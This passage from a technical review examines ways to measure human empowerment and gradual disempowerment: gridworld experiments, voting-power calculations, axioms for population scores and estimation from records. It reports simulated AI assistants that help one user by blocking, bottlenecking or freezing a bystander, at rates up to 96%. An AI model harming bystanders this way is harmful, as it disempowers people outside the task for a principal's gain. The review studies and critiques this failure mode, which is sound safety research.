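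The paper also has a theorem about trade-off actions, which raise the user's long-run influence by at least $\delta_U$ and lower the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant would, added up over time with the same discount. Let $\kappa$ be an assumed limit on how much the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does. In outline, the theorem states that

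$$D_B \;\ge\; \delta_B\,\eta - \kappa.$$

If each trade-off action reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, $\eta$ is 3, and the other gains are at most 0.1 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits.

The theorem adds little to its assumptions. It assumes a loss and a cap on the gains that might offset it, then subtracts one from the other. The assumed loss $\delta_B$ already covers the bystander's whole future, so the definition of a trade-off action contains most of the conclusion. The bound doesn't depend on the user's gain, so it would also hold for actions that harmed the bystander and helped nobody. The theorem is useful for keeping track of losses and gains, but it doesn't predict where trade-off actions exist or whether an assistant will learn to take them, so Yang and colleagues needed experiments to answer those questions.

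### Disempower-Grid

The test suite Disempower-Grid is a set of small simulated worlds with walls, movable blocks, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching their own goal. One person's reward doesn't depend on the other's, so they have no built-in conflict. Only the assistant can move the blocks.

In the main experiment, the grids are five squares by five, influence is measured over three steps, and the baseline is an assistant that acts at random. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four conditions, which differ in what the assistant can do. In one condition, the assistant can freeze the bystander for a few steps.

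The experiments compared an assistant that raises the user's empowerment with one that uses goal inference, which maximizes the user's chance of reaching their goal. The goal-inference assistant could observe the user's goal, so wrong guesses don't explain the harm it did to the bystander. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| Assistant's objective | Three conditions without freezing | Condition with freezing |
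|---|---|---|
| User's empowerment | 43%, 56%, 31% | 27% |
| User's goal | 49%, 61%, 58% | 96% |

Harm to bystanders is therefore common under both objectives, not just empowerment, and knowing the user's goal did not make the assistant safer for others. In two of the three conditions without freezing, the objectives differ by only five or six percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 layouts each. In the third, the gap between 31% and 58% is too large to attribute to chance.

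When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the goal-based assistant had its highest rate and the empowerment assistant had its lowest. A likely explanation is that the goal-based assistant has a particular route to keep clear. Freezing a bystander who is off the route stops them from wandering onto it, and doesn't lower the assistant's reward, which doesn't include the bystander. The empowerment assistant has no single route to protect. Its reward depends on how well the user's moves determine where the user ends up, and a frozen bystander beside the user blocks a square that a moving one might have left. Freezing can therefore lower this assistant's reward in some positions, though it raises it in others.

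The random reference assistant may also contribute, because it chooses freezing as readily as any other action and so reduces the bystander's influence too. A trained assistant that seldom froze anyone could then look good by comparison. The fall to 27% is much less certain than the rise to 96%, since 27% is only four points below the next lowest rate. Empowerment assistants can still learn to use the freeze action despite the low rate. In a hand-built layout from the first version of the paper, the assistant used it more and more as training went on, and the user's empowerment rose as the bystander's fell.

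### How the harm happens

Yang and colleagues trace the harm to blocking, bottlenecks and omission. In blocking, the most direct of the three, the assistant moves a block into the bystander's way or stands there itself. Bottlenecks make blocking far more damaging, because a single block in a passage one square wide cuts off everything beyond it.

The first version of the paper shows both in one layout. The user starts in a corner behind a block, and the bystander has to leave through a narrow hallway. The assistant pushes the block to the right, which frees the user but closes the hallway. It could help the user just as much by stepping aside instead. It could also pull the block back afterwards, but it never does, because it places no value on an open hallway.

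The result did not depend on the exact measure of influence. The researchers also trained assistants on three other measures: the variance of the user's later positions, the number of states the user could reach, and the entropy of the user's later state. All of these assistants disempowered the bystander. Limiting an assistant's abilities also does not guarantee that it will do less harm. When the researchers allowed the assistant to push blocks but not pull them, it helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much.

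Omission is harder to judge. Suppose a block stands in the bystander's way from the start. A random assistant will sometimes move it by accident, while a trained assistant busy helping the user leaves it alone. The trained assistant has disempowered the bystander relative to the random one but has done nothing to them relative to an assistant that never moves, so whether this counts as harm depends entirely on the reference. Using a random assistant as the reference can also hide harm. Random assistants get in people's way, so a bystander may be better off with a purposeful assistant that ignores them than with a random one, yet worse off than with no assistant at all. Rates measured against a motionless assistant could be higher or lower than those in the table.

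### How far the rates carry over

The program that generates the layouts starts the user in a cramped spot, puts blocks right beside them, and keeps the remaining blocks away from the bystander's shortest path. The user therefore begins with little influence to lose and the bystander with a good deal. The 43% rate shows that the harm can occur in layouts that weren't designed by hand to cause it. Because the layouts aren't a sample of ordinary rooms, the rate doesn't estimate how often a household robot would cause the harm.

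How often the assistant disempowers the bystander depends on the layout. In the first version of the paper, the researchers made 110 variations of the hallway layout by moving the key and the goal, and kept the walls, blocks and starting positions the same. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the block there. The researchers called the harm "nearly universal", but that was true only for this arrangement of walls. With more varied layouts, the rates fell to between 27% and 56%.

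The estimate of influence is also rough. For each possible first action, a program simulates many three-step futures in which everything else, including the person's own later steps, is random. It then calculates the mutual information between the first action and the person's final square. The random steps make the first action's effect harder to detect. On an open line where a person steps left or right each time, three deliberate steps give 2 bits of empowerment, but this method gives 0.31.

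The first version wrongly describes the estimate as a lower bound on effective empowerment. A person who always steps left has an effective empowerment of zero, but the method would still give them 0.31 bits. It measures the influence that somebody moving at random would have in the person's place. This is a reasonable way to detect a blocked path nearby, though a path blocked four squares away doesn't affect the estimate until the person gets closer.

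The simulated people in the revised experiments only follow a standard route-planning algorithm toward their goals. They don't learn how the assistant behaves, ask it to move or make agreements with each other. A real person who found a box blocking the hallway would usually push it aside or complain, and the harm would be brief. In other settings, people can't undo what the assistant did, for instance when it has taken the last appointment or used up a shared budget. The grids fit those cases better, but they include only movement and blocks. Yang and colleagues leave non-spatial settings, including those with language models, to later work.

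### Counting both people

The obvious remedy is to put the bystander's influence in the objective. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum

$$J_U(\pi) + J_B(\pi),$$

where $J_U$ is the user's effective empowerment over time. They had expected this to leave much of the problem in place. Instead, across the 106 variations of the hallway layout where the original assistant did harm, the bystander gained influence in 52% and showed no significant change in the other 48%. (An appendix to the first version gives nearly the reverse, with 51 layouts where the bystander gained and 55 where they still lost some influence during training.) Where the bystander gained, their empowerment averaged only 2% more than with a random assistant, so the joint objective mostly prevented harm and added little beyond that.

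Across the same 106 layouts, this assistant gave the user a significantly lower reward, and the bystander a significantly higher one, than an assistant that counted only the user. In the original hallway layout, the user was still better off than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues point out that whether this is a good trade depends on whose interests the assistant should serve. Someone who buys a wheelchair robot may not want it to work half for the neighbours, who in turn may not accept a robot that ignores them.

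Maximizing the sum also protects the bystander only weakly. A bit for the bystander counts the same as a bit for the user, so the assistant would still take 0.5 bits from the bystander to give the user 0.6. The good results for bystanders come from variations of a single layout where the worst harm was avoidable, and they don't show what would happen when one person can gain only if the other loses. The objective becomes harder to use with more people, because the assistant must know what each of them can do. With more than two, someone must also choose how to combine their power, and a plain sum is only one option.

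In an earlier conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) were more optimistic. They reported extensions of empowerment that let an assistant empower one person without harming another. They had caregiving in mind, where relatives and carers share a home with the person who needs help. The abstract gives no formulas or figures for these extensions, and the later experiments suggest that protecting the bystander involves a trade-off.

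Yang and colleagues credit the joint objective to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, but that paper used different quantities. Programs that train together as a team often learn to expect particular behaviour from their partners instead of reacting to what the partners do. To fix this, van der Heiden and colleagues added a reward for *social empowerment*, in either of two forms. Their transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from one agent's action to another agent's next action, and it is high when the second agent responds reliably to the first. Their joint empowerment is the capacity of the channel from all the agents' actions, taken together, to the next state.

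Both forms helped. Compared with a standard training method, joint empowerment raised the success rate from 80.5% to 95.9% in a task where three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, and cut collisions from 53.3% to 13.3%. In a simulator with three cars, it reduced collisions at junctions from 12.7% to 5.6%. Transfer empowerment helped a listener follow a speaker's directions to a target, raising the success rate from 40.5% to 61.1% in the harder version of the task. In a follow-up, *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022), transfer empowerment again helped most on harder tasks. But the agents in the 2020 experiments shared a single reward, so a move that hurt one of them hurt them all. The results are evidence that social empowerment improves teamwork, but they don't show how it affects a bystander whose losses don't reduce the assistant's reward.

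Joint empowerment can also differ greatly from the sum that Yang and colleagues used. If two people flip the staircase light at random, neither has any influence over it and the sum of their empowerment is zero. Their joint empowerment is still 1 bit, because they could set the light either way if they cooperated. van der Heiden and colleagues describe it as the empowerment the agents would have as a single organism. This description suits a team of cars from one manufacturer better than two strangers on a staircase. Neither quantity depends on who has the influence. If two housemates have a lamp each and one takes over both switches, the sum and the joint empowerment both stay at 2 bits.

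## Combining individual influence into a figure for a population

Gradual disempowerment would happen to a whole society, so a measure must combine the influence of many people to detect it. One obvious total is the sum of everyone's empowerment. Another is joint capacity, the capacity of the channel whose input is everyone's actions taken together, as if they could all coordinate. Both totals are misleading even for something as simple as a majority vote.

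### A vote among 101 people

Suppose 101 people vote yes or no, the majority wins, and $S'$ is only which side wins. (The figures for this vote are original calculations from the definitions, not results from a published study.) If the other 100 people each vote by tossing a fair coin, a voter decides the result only when the others split 50–50. The probability of that is

$$\psi = \binom{100}{50}\Big/2^{100} \approx 0.080.$$

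A voter's side wins with probability $0.5 + \psi/2$, or about 54%, whichever way they vote. The vote is therefore like the faulty light switch, but with a failure rate of 46% instead of 10%. Each voter's empowerment is about 0.0046 bits.

The 101 voters have about 0.46 bits between them. This total barely depends on the size of the electorate. With $n$ voters, $\psi$ is close to $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ and each voter has about $\psi^2/(2\ln 2)$ bits, so the sum tends to

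$$n\cdot\frac{2}{\pi n}\cdot\frac{1}{2\ln 2} = \frac{1}{\pi\ln 2} \approx 0.46 \text{ bits}.$$

Joint capacity is 1 bit, because the voters could produce either result if they agreed on it. The sum of the individual capacities is lower because most of the information is in combinations of votes. All 101 ballots together determine who won, although any one of them gives almost no information about it. The gap is wider if $S'$ is the exact count, since the sum is then about 0.72 bits and joint capacity is $\log_2 102$, or 6.67 bits.

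| How the group decides | Sum of individual empowerment | Joint capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, others evenly split on average | 0.46 bits | 1 bit |
| Majority vote, others lean 60–40 | 0.09 bits | 1 bit |
| One person's vote decides, the rest don't count | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Joint capacity is the same for a democracy and a dictatorship, so it would not change if one replaced the other. The sum of individual influence does change, but in the wrong direction, since it more than doubles when one person takes over.

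A voter's empowerment depends heavily on how other people behave. In the 60–40 row, each of the others votes yes with a probability of 60%, which reduces the chance of a tie to about 1% and a voter's empowerment to 0.0009 bits. With 1,001 voters and the same lean, a voter is decisive about once in 30 billion votes, and the sum of all the voters' empowerment is less than three billionths of a bit. Joint capacity is still 1 bit, because it is maximized over every way the group could vote, including ways it never would.

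Political scientists have their own measures of voting power, and *Voting power* (2010) restated the problem in terms of information theory. It separates two notions of a voter's power. *Control* is the average uncertainty about the result that remains when everyone else has voted. *Informativeness* is the average reduction in uncertainty about the result when only that voter has voted. In the evenly split vote, control is 0.080 bits, because one full bit remains in the 8% of cases where the others tie, and informativeness is 0.0046 bits. Summed over 101 voters, control is about 8 bits and keeps growing with the square root of the electorate, although the result contains only 1 bit. A dictatorship scores 1 bit on both sums, so the majority vote ranks above it on total control but below it on total informativeness.

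The distinction matters most when votes depend on each other, a case *Voting power* was designed to cover. Suppose everyone follows the same newspaper's recommendation, which is equally likely to be yes or no. Any single ballot reveals the result, so each voter's informativeness is 1 bit, but each voter's control is zero because the other 100 ballots decide the result. Empowerment is also zero, since it measures how the result would change if the voter's action were *set* to yes or no.

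### What coordination adds

Capdepuy and colleagues analysed their corridor as a *multiple-access channel*, which has several senders and one receiver. They distinguish two capacities, both maxima of $I(A,B;R)$ for people $A$ and $B$ and a result $R$. *Total capacity* is the maximum over independent choices by $A$ and $B$. *Joint capacity* also includes coordinated choices, so it is never lower.

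Total capacity and joint capacity are equal in the 101-person vote, because the ballots determine the result and voting by independent coin tosses already makes both results equally likely. They differ in an example from Capdepuy and colleagues that works like a vote between two people, with ties broken by a coin toss. If each person votes at random, they tie half the time and the coin decides, so total capacity is 0.5 bits. If they always vote the same way as each other, the coin never matters and joint capacity is 1 bit. Each person's own empowerment is 0.19 bits when the other votes at random, so the sum is 0.38 bits, less than either capacity.

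Coordination exactly doubles the capacity in this example. Capdepuy and colleagues searched a large set of two-person channels and found none where coordination more than doubled it, though they had no general proof. The gain in capacity can also exceed the amount of information the two people's choices must share to produce it. In a channel where each person contributes 0 or 1 and the result is the total, coordination raises capacity from 1.5 bits to 1.585, a gain of 0.085 bits, and the choices need to share only 0.082 bits.

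But coordination has to come from somewhere, such as a conversation, a leader or a broadcast that both people hear. Capdepuy and colleagues call this common source $C$ and prove that

$$\max I(A,B;R\mid C) = \text{total capacity}.$$

For an observer who already knows the common source, coordinated people add no more information than independent people could. In the two-person vote, suppose both voters follow a columnist who recommends yes or no at random. The result carries a full bit, but all of it comes from the columnist. Joint capacity still counts it as the voters' influence. This is a serious defect in a measure of disempowerment, because a population that took all its instructions from a single AI adviser would keep its full joint capacity.

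A multiple-access channel doesn't really have one capacity. It has a *capacity region*, which is the set of all pairs of rates that the two senders can achieve at the same time. For independent choices with given probabilities, the pair $(R_A, R_B)$ must satisfy

$$R_A \le I(A;R\mid B),\qquad R_B \le I(B;R\mid A),\qquad R_A+R_B \le I(A,B;R).$$

For the staircase light with two switches, the region is a triangle. Either person can have the whole bit, or they can divide it in any proportion. With 101 people, the region has 101 dimensions and a limit for every possible group. A total measures how far out the region extends but not where the population is within it, which determines how unequal people's influence is. Reducing the region to one number therefore requires a judgement about how to weigh one person's influence against another's.

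### Heitzig and Potham's rule

Heitzig and Potham make that judgement explicitly. They start from each person's individual power, $I_h$, which measures in bits how many possible goals the person could reach and how reliably. The results that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved about individual power are for one person and one robot, so they offer no way to combine several people. Heitzig and Potham's rule for a population $\mathcal{H}$ is

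$$P = -\log_2\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}} 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

Each person contributes a penalty, $2^{-\xi I_h}$, that shrinks as their power grows. The parameter $\xi$ sets the degree of inequality aversion. With $\xi = 1$, two people who have 2 bits each contribute a penalty of 1/4 each, so $P = 1$. If one has 0 bits and the other 4, the penalties are 1 and 1/16, and $P$ is about −0.09. The two people's bits add up to 4 in both cases. The unequal pair even has more options in total, 17 against 8, since 4 bits corresponds to 16 goals the person can reach with certainty and 0 bits to one.

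The rule follows from a set of axioms. $P$ must depend only on individual power, regardless of who has it, and must rise continuously when anyone's power rises. A person who is equally powerful in two situations must not affect which situation ranks higher. Adding an "all powerful" person, whose individual power is infinite, must leave $P$ unchanged. These requirements imply that $P$ is a function of a sum, $F\bigl(\sum_h f(I_h)\bigr)$.

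The next axiom is that a common delay must not change the ranking. If everybody's goals take longer to reach, so that every capability shrinks by the same factor, everybody loses the same number of bits. Only three shapes for $f$ keep the ranking the same after such a loss:

- A straight line, which gives the plain sum.
- A rising exponential, which rewards concentrating power in a few people.
- The negative exponential in the formula, which penalizes it.

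To choose between them, Heitzig and Potham add an axiom of inequality aversion, under which a transfer of bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise $P$, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. Alternatively, they require that some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to another. Either axiom leaves only the negative exponential. The axiom about the all-powerful person already excludes the other two, because under them such a person would add an infinite amount. Anyone who finds the inequality aversion too strong therefore has to reject the axiom about the all-powerful person as well.

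The logarithm in front comes from a requirement that power over unrelated matters add up. The axioms impose this requirement only for a population of one, and it can't hold for larger ones. For example, if two people each have 2 bits of power in the kitchen and 2 in the garden, $P$ is 1 for either place alone but 3 for both together, whereas adding would give 2.

The rule ranks majority voting above dictatorship in the example of the evenly split vote, which joint capacity and the sum of empowerment failed to do. Suppose the only goals are "yes wins" and "no wins", and the exponent $\zeta$ in individual power is 2, as Heitzig and Potham recommend. Under majority voting, each voter can reach either goal with a probability of 54%, which gives −0.78 bits of individual power, and $P$ is −7.44. Under a dictator whose choice is equally likely to be yes or no, the dictator has 1 bit, the other 100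 people have −1 bit each, and $P$ is −7.65. The difference is only 0.21 bits, and it falls to 0.07 if the list of goals includes one that the present state already fulfils, as Heitzig and Potham require.

The result is much less convincing when the other voters lean 60–40 towards yes. A voter who wants yes then succeeds 98% of the time, and one who wants no succeeds 3% of the time. Individual power rises to −0.05 bits and $P$ to −6.71, although each voter is far less likely to affect the result. This happens because setting $\zeta = 2$ makes individual power favor reliability, so one almost certain goal scores higher than two even chances. A rise in the population score over ten years could therefore mean that people had gained control or that events had become more predictable regardless of what people did.

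### How strongly the rule protects the weakest

Heitzig and Potham prove that the rule protects a person's last bit of choice. If $k \le 2^{\xi}-1$, raising $k$ people from 1 bit each to any higher level can't make up for reducing another person from 1 bit to 0. Before the change, the $k+1$ people contribute a total penalty of $(k+1)2^{-\xi}$, which is at most 1. Afterwards, their total exceeds 1, because the person with 0 bits contributes 1 and the others still contribute something.

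In the 2025 version of their work, Heitzig and Potham suggested $\xi = 1$ for this purpose. At that value $k$ is 1, so the guarantee covers a trade with only one other person. Two others could make up for the loss if each rose from 1 bit to just over 2. With 100 others, a gain of 0.015 bits each is enough. To protect one person's last bit against any gain to 100 others, $\xi$ must be at least $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7, and for a world of 8 billion people it must be about 33.

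Heitzig and Potham expect some readers to find their inequality aversion extreme, and defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights. In a large population, the complaint that it is too weak is at least as strong. With $\xi = 1$, the rule will sacrifice one person's last choice for a benefit that nobody else would notice. Raising $\xi$ to 33 makes the result depend almost entirely on the least powerful person. The protection that any given value of $\xi$ provides varies with the size of the population.

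The formula also has no special term for a person's last bit. If everyone starts with 11 bits, a fall from 11 to 10 gets the same protection as a fall from 1 to 0 when everyone starts with 1. This follows from the axiom about delays, under which only differences between people's scores can affect the ranking. Many people would say that losing one's only choice is worse than going from 2,048 options to 1,024, even if everyone else starts with the same number of options.

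Heitzig and Potham expect, without a formal analysis, that an assistant following this rule would generally split a budget equally between two people if each extra unit of money adds no more bits than the last. An equal split can score worse if power rises steeply with resources. Suppose the whole budget buys one bicycle, which gives its owner 1 bit, while half the money buys nothing useful. An equal split leaves both people with 0 bits and $P = -1$, whereas buying the bicycle gives $P = -0.58$. The assistant would therefore buy the bicycle, and $P$ is the same whichever person gets it.

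### Adding up over time and risk

An assistant's actions affect the future, and their results are uncertain, so Heitzig and Potham extend the rule in two more steps. The long-term score at time $t$ is

$$L = -\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P_u}\right)^{\!\rho}\,\right],$$

where $P_u$ is the population score at time $u$ and $\gamma_r$ discounts later times. The parameter $\eta$ sets how much the score penalizes ups and downs over time, and $\rho$ sets how much it penalizes uncertainty. The axioms for these steps would also permit an assistant that is indifferent to both or even likes them. Heitzig and Potham choose the averse versions because of the incentives they want the assistant to have.

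Suppose $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both 1 and only one future moment counts. If $P$ is certain to be 2 bits, $L$ is 2. If $P$ is equally likely to be 0 or 4 bits, its average is still 2 but $L$ is only 0.91. Disasters dominate the score even when they are improbable. If there is a 1% chance that $P$ falls to −10 and it otherwise stays at 2, $L$ is about −3.4. An assistant with this objective would give up much ordinary power to avoid a small risk of collapse, which is probably what people worried about disempowerment would want. Its choices would also be very sensitive to errors in its estimates of small probabilities.

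A drawback of combining people first and times second is that the result doesn't depend on whether the same person stays powerless. In a society where two people take turns over two periods, each has 4 bits in one period and 0 in the other. In a second society, one person has 4 bits in both periods and the other has 0 in both. Every period contains one powerful and one powerless person in both societies, so $L$ is the same for both. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that calculates each person's lifetime power first and then combines people. With $\xi = 2$, $\eta = \rho = 1$ and no discounting, this gives −1.17 for taking turns and −2.01 for permanent inequality.

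They keep the original order mainly for practical reasons. That order gives a figure for the present population, which people can use to compare generations or assess the balance between humanity and AI, and it suits the standard methods for training an assistant. It is also the usual order in the economics of growth and climate change. For measuring disempowerment, though, it matters whether the same people are always at the bottom, so there is a good case for calculating both.

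### More people, lower score

Under this rule, adding a person of ordinary power lowers $P$. If each person has 2 bits, $P$ is 1 for two people, 0.42 for three and 0 for four. In general, $P = \xi I - \log_2 n$ for $n$ people with $I$ bits each, so $P$ falls by 1 bit whenever the population doubles, even if nobody is worse off.

This follows directly from two of the axioms. Adding a person with infinite power leaves $P$ unchanged, and $P$ must rise with each person's power, so adding anyone with less than infinite power lowers $P$. Heitzig and Potham say $P$ can be read as negative disempowerment, and on that reading the result makes some sense, since a larger population has more people who lack complete power. But $P$ is alarming as an objective, because an assistant that maximized it would have a reason to discourage births.

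Deaths are also a problem, because their effect on $P$ depends on whether the calculation still counts the dead. Suppose one of the three people with 2 bits dies. $P$ rises from 0.42 to 1 if the calculation drops them from the population, but falls to −0.58 if it keeps them with 0 bits. A safe version would need to keep counting people who die, and would also need a rule for people who haven't been born.

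Averaging the penalties instead of adding them removes the effect of population size, so any number of people with 2 bits each would score 2 (with $\xi = 1$). This version is better for comparing one decade with another, because population growth alone wouldn't look like disempowerment. But it breaks the axiom about the all-powerful person, since adding such a person would lower the average penalty and raise the score. Leaving the weakest people out of the count would also still raise the score. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that applying their metrics to very large populations is likely to raise problems of population ethics and of deciding who counts as human.

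The extension over time has the same feature, because every further moment adds a penalty. If discounting is negligible, two moments at $P = 2$ score 1, whereas one scores 2. If history can end in the assistant's model, ending it early therefore scores higher. Heitzig and Potham avoid this in their analysis of the pause and destroy buttons by making the state after destruction continue forever, with a penalty at every step. Any real use of the objective would need the same precaution for every way the future could end.

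### Goals that nobody can reach alone

Because $P$ depends only on individual power, it can miss what people can do together. Suppose 100 workers can shut down a plant if all of them strike, and each worker expects each of the others to join independently with a probability of 90%. One worker's capability for this goal is then $0.9^{99}$, or about 0.00003, which adds almost nothing to their individual power. If the workers can organize the strike as a group, however, they are certain to be able to reach the goal.

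Now suppose the company stops the workers from contacting each other, and the chance that any one of them would join falls to zero. The workers have lost their main source of influence over the company, but $P$ hardly changes, because no individual had much of that influence. Votes, strikes and boycotts, which people use to deliberately steer a society, all work like this to some extent.

Heitzig and Potham mention a possible remedy in a footnote but don't develop it. Each group could have a collective power score, calculated from the goals it can reach by acting together, and $P$ could combine the scores of all groups instead of all individuals. Twenty people form more than a million groups, so in practice someone would have to choose which ones to include. Someone would also have to decide how well each group can coordinate, because a score that assumed perfect coordination would, like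 joint capacity, give a trade union and 100 strangers the same figure.

Heitzig and Potham also leave out people's ability to affect each other's power. A teacher or judge can greatly change what others are able to do. The rule counts this ability only if the effect on others is one of the teacher's or judge's possible goals.

### What empowered groups do

The figures for the vote depend on an assumption about how the other voters behave, such as that they toss coins. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* instead derives the other agents' behaviour. It uses an *interference channel*, in which each agent sends a signal to its own later state and the other agents' actions count as noise, as with the two linked pendulums.

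The calculation starts with a guess at how each agent varies its actions. The program then adjusts one agent's variations at a time to maximize that agent's capacity, given the noise from the others. It repeats this until no agent's capacity can be raised by changing that agent alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. Computation grows with the square of the number of agents, but most pairs hardly affect each other. In a simulated flock, the average influence between agents was more than 700 times weaker in the second-nearest band of distances than in the nearest, so the program could ignore most pairs.

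There can be more than one equilibrium, each with a different sum. In the 101-person vote, everyone tossing a coin is an equilibrium, and it gives the sum of 0.46 bits. Everyone always voting yes is also an equilibrium, because no single voter can change the result, and it gives a sum of zero. The linear approximation used for the flock has only one equilibrium under known conditions, but a vote doesn't fit that approximation.

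The main group experiment simulates a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. If they follow only this tendency, they soon all head the same way, and their average empowerment falls steadily, because an agent that turns away then turns back to match its neighbours. In a second run, each agent also steers to maximize its own empowerment over its heading. Average empowerment stays much higher, and the flock splits into two streams that move in opposite directions, so the headings almost cancel out.

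The average would therefore rank the divided flock above the united one. Whether the divided flock is better off depends on what the agents need to do. The measure includes only each agent's control over its own heading, so arriving somewhere together does not raise it. People often accept less individual freedom to achieve a joint result, as members of an orchestra do, and this would lower an average of individual empowerment.

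The result also depends on the outcome each agent tries to control. The researchers contrast their flock with earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, whose simulated agents kept as many future *views* open as possible. Those agents stayed together and moved in the same direction. Two reasonable ways of keeping options open produced opposite kinds of group, which is a reason for caution in predicting how a society of people with more options would behave.

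The researchers also suggest that a highly empowered group may be unusually easy to steer. They compare such a group to ants carrying a large load, where one briefly informed ant can redirect the team and get it through a maze that no ant could solve alone. They haven't tested this idea in their simulations. If it is right, high individual empowerment wouldn't protect a group from outside control, because an outsider could supply the steering signal as easily as a member could.

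## Measuring human influence in a working society

No published study appears to have calculated empowerment for a real institution, such as a parliament, a company or a court. The nearest work is *Voting power*, whose method can use actual voting records instead of assuming that people vote by coin toss, but it covers only votes. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) calculates empowerment for a lattice of sites that influence their neighbours, a standard toy model of group behaviour. Average empowerment was highest when the influence between neighbours was strong enough to put most sites in the same state. In the 101-person vote, by contrast, each voter's influence shrinks as the others come to agree. Results from one model therefore may not hold in another, and nobody has a tested model of a whole society.

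### Choices, outcomes and the link between them

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much influence the residents of a town have over new building projects. The calculation needs:

- a set of choices, such as staying silent, objecting or organizing a petition
- a set of outcomes, such as the council approving or refusing a project
- a model of how institutions and AI systems turn the choices into outcomes, which is $p(s'\mid a)$ in the formula for empowerment.

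Measuring empowerment requires a model of how likely each outcome is after each action. The programmer writes this model for a maze, but in a town it is the hardest part of the measurement because it has to cover everyone else's behaviour, including the officials who read objections and any software that sorts them. If the council starts using an AI system to summarize objections, every probability in the model may change, and they may change again when the supplier updates the system.

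The choice of outcome categories matters just as much. Suppose the council refuses 10% of projects when a resident stays silent and 20% when the resident objects. If the only outcomes are "approved" and "refused", the resident has about 0.014 bits of empowerment. If the council also sends a letter to everyone who objects, and the researcher counts the letter as part of the outcome, empowerment rises to 1 bit, because the letter shows for certain whether the resident objected. If the objection form lists 16 reasons and the letter repeats the one the resident ticked, there are 17 distinguishable results, including silence, and empowerment is 4.09 bits. The resident's influence over what gets built is the same in all three calculations.

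Splitting an outcome into finer categories can never lower capacity, so a researcher who records more detail will tend to find more influence. People in the town would have reason to argue about which details to count, because a council could raise its score by sending more letters.

Merging choices causes a different problem. In a second hypothetical town, the council approves everything unless a lawyer writes the objection, in which case it refuses half the time. If lawyers write one objection in ten, the records show that objecting works 5% of the time. That figure rises if more residents hire lawyers, even though neither kind of objection has become more effective. Merging the two kinds makes the channel appear to depend on people's habits and hides the choice that affects the outcome, which is whether to hire a lawyer.

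### Why records of behaviour are not enough

Capacity depends on every action people could take, but records cover only the actions they took. If nobody in the town has ever organized a petition, the records can't be used to estimate the probability of what one would achieve, and it might do nothing or might stop any project.

Even complete records may not show how much influence people have. Suppose every parent in a district sends their children to school. If the authorities would force any child who stayed at home to attend, a parent has almost no influence over attendance. If parents are free to keep their children at home but none of them wants to, each has 1 bit of influence. The attendance register is the same in both cases, and effective empowerment is zero in both.

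Common choices are easier to study, but records of them can still mislead. If residents object mainly to bad projects that the council would have refused anyway, projects with objections will be refused more often even if nobody reads the objections. The best evidence would therefore come from experiments. Researchers could, for example, choose at random which projects receive a letter of objection, but they can't randomly assign strikes or revolutions, which are among the options that matter most to a society's total influence.

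### False influence from small samples

Estimates based on counting find influence where there is none if the records are too few, as with the 100 disconnected buttons. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives a formula for the approximate size of the error. For $r$ actions, $s$ outcomes and $n$ independent records, the estimate is too high on average by

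$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n}\ \text{nats}.$$

With 10 actions, 100 outcomes and 1,000 records, this bias is 0.45 nats, or 0.64 bits. If the actions and outcomes are unrelated, the true value is zero and the entire estimate is error. That error is larger than the 0.53 bits of influence a person has over a lamp with a faulty switch.

The formula works best with many records for each combination of action and outcome. Here there are 1,000 combinations, so each has one record on average, and if the data are evenly spread, the error is closer to 0.75 bits. Bâ proposes subtracting the formula's value from the estimate and illustrates the correction with motor insurance, using three age classes and four levels of claim severity. The correction works well for those 12 combinations, but with 1,000 it would leave about 0.1 bits of false influence.

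The error could also produce a false decline. Suppose the town moves its records online and the number of usable cases rises from 1,000 to 10,000, while actions and outcomes remain unrelated. The uncorrected estimate falls from about 0.75 bits to 0.07, which a researcher looking for disempowerment would read as people losing over 90% of their influence.

Very small amounts of influence are harder still to detect. Each voter in the evenly split vote has about 0.0046 bits of influence. With two choices and two results, the error after $n$ elections is about $0.72/n$ bits, so it takes more than 150 elections for the error to shrink to the size of one voter's influence.

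### The satisfaction floor

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a measure that ordinary records can support. It gives up on capacity and instead puts a minimum on goal revelation, the information that events carry about the goal a person was pursuing. They call this minimum the satisfaction floor, and it depends on two averages:

- *efficacy*, $\bar P$, the share of cases in which people reach the goal they pursue
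- *specificity*, $\bar K$, the average number of listed goals that an outcome satisfies, whether or not the person was pursuing them.

If there are $N$ goals on the list, an outcome satisfies a randomly chosen one with probability $q = \bar K/N$. The floor measures how far people's success rate is from this rate of chance success:

$$I(G;\xi) \;\ge\; \bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{q} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-q}.$$

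For each case, the formula considers only whether the outcome satisfied the person's goal, not how they got there or how long it took. Leaving out those details can only lose information, so the result is a lower bound.

Suppose a town's help service handles 16 kinds of request, and each outcome satisfies 2 of them on average, so the chance success rate is 12.5%. If 80% of people get what they came for, the floor is 1.72 bits. If only 50% do, the floor is 0.60 bits. The success rate has fallen by three-eighths but the floor by nearly two-thirds, because the new rate is much closer to chance.

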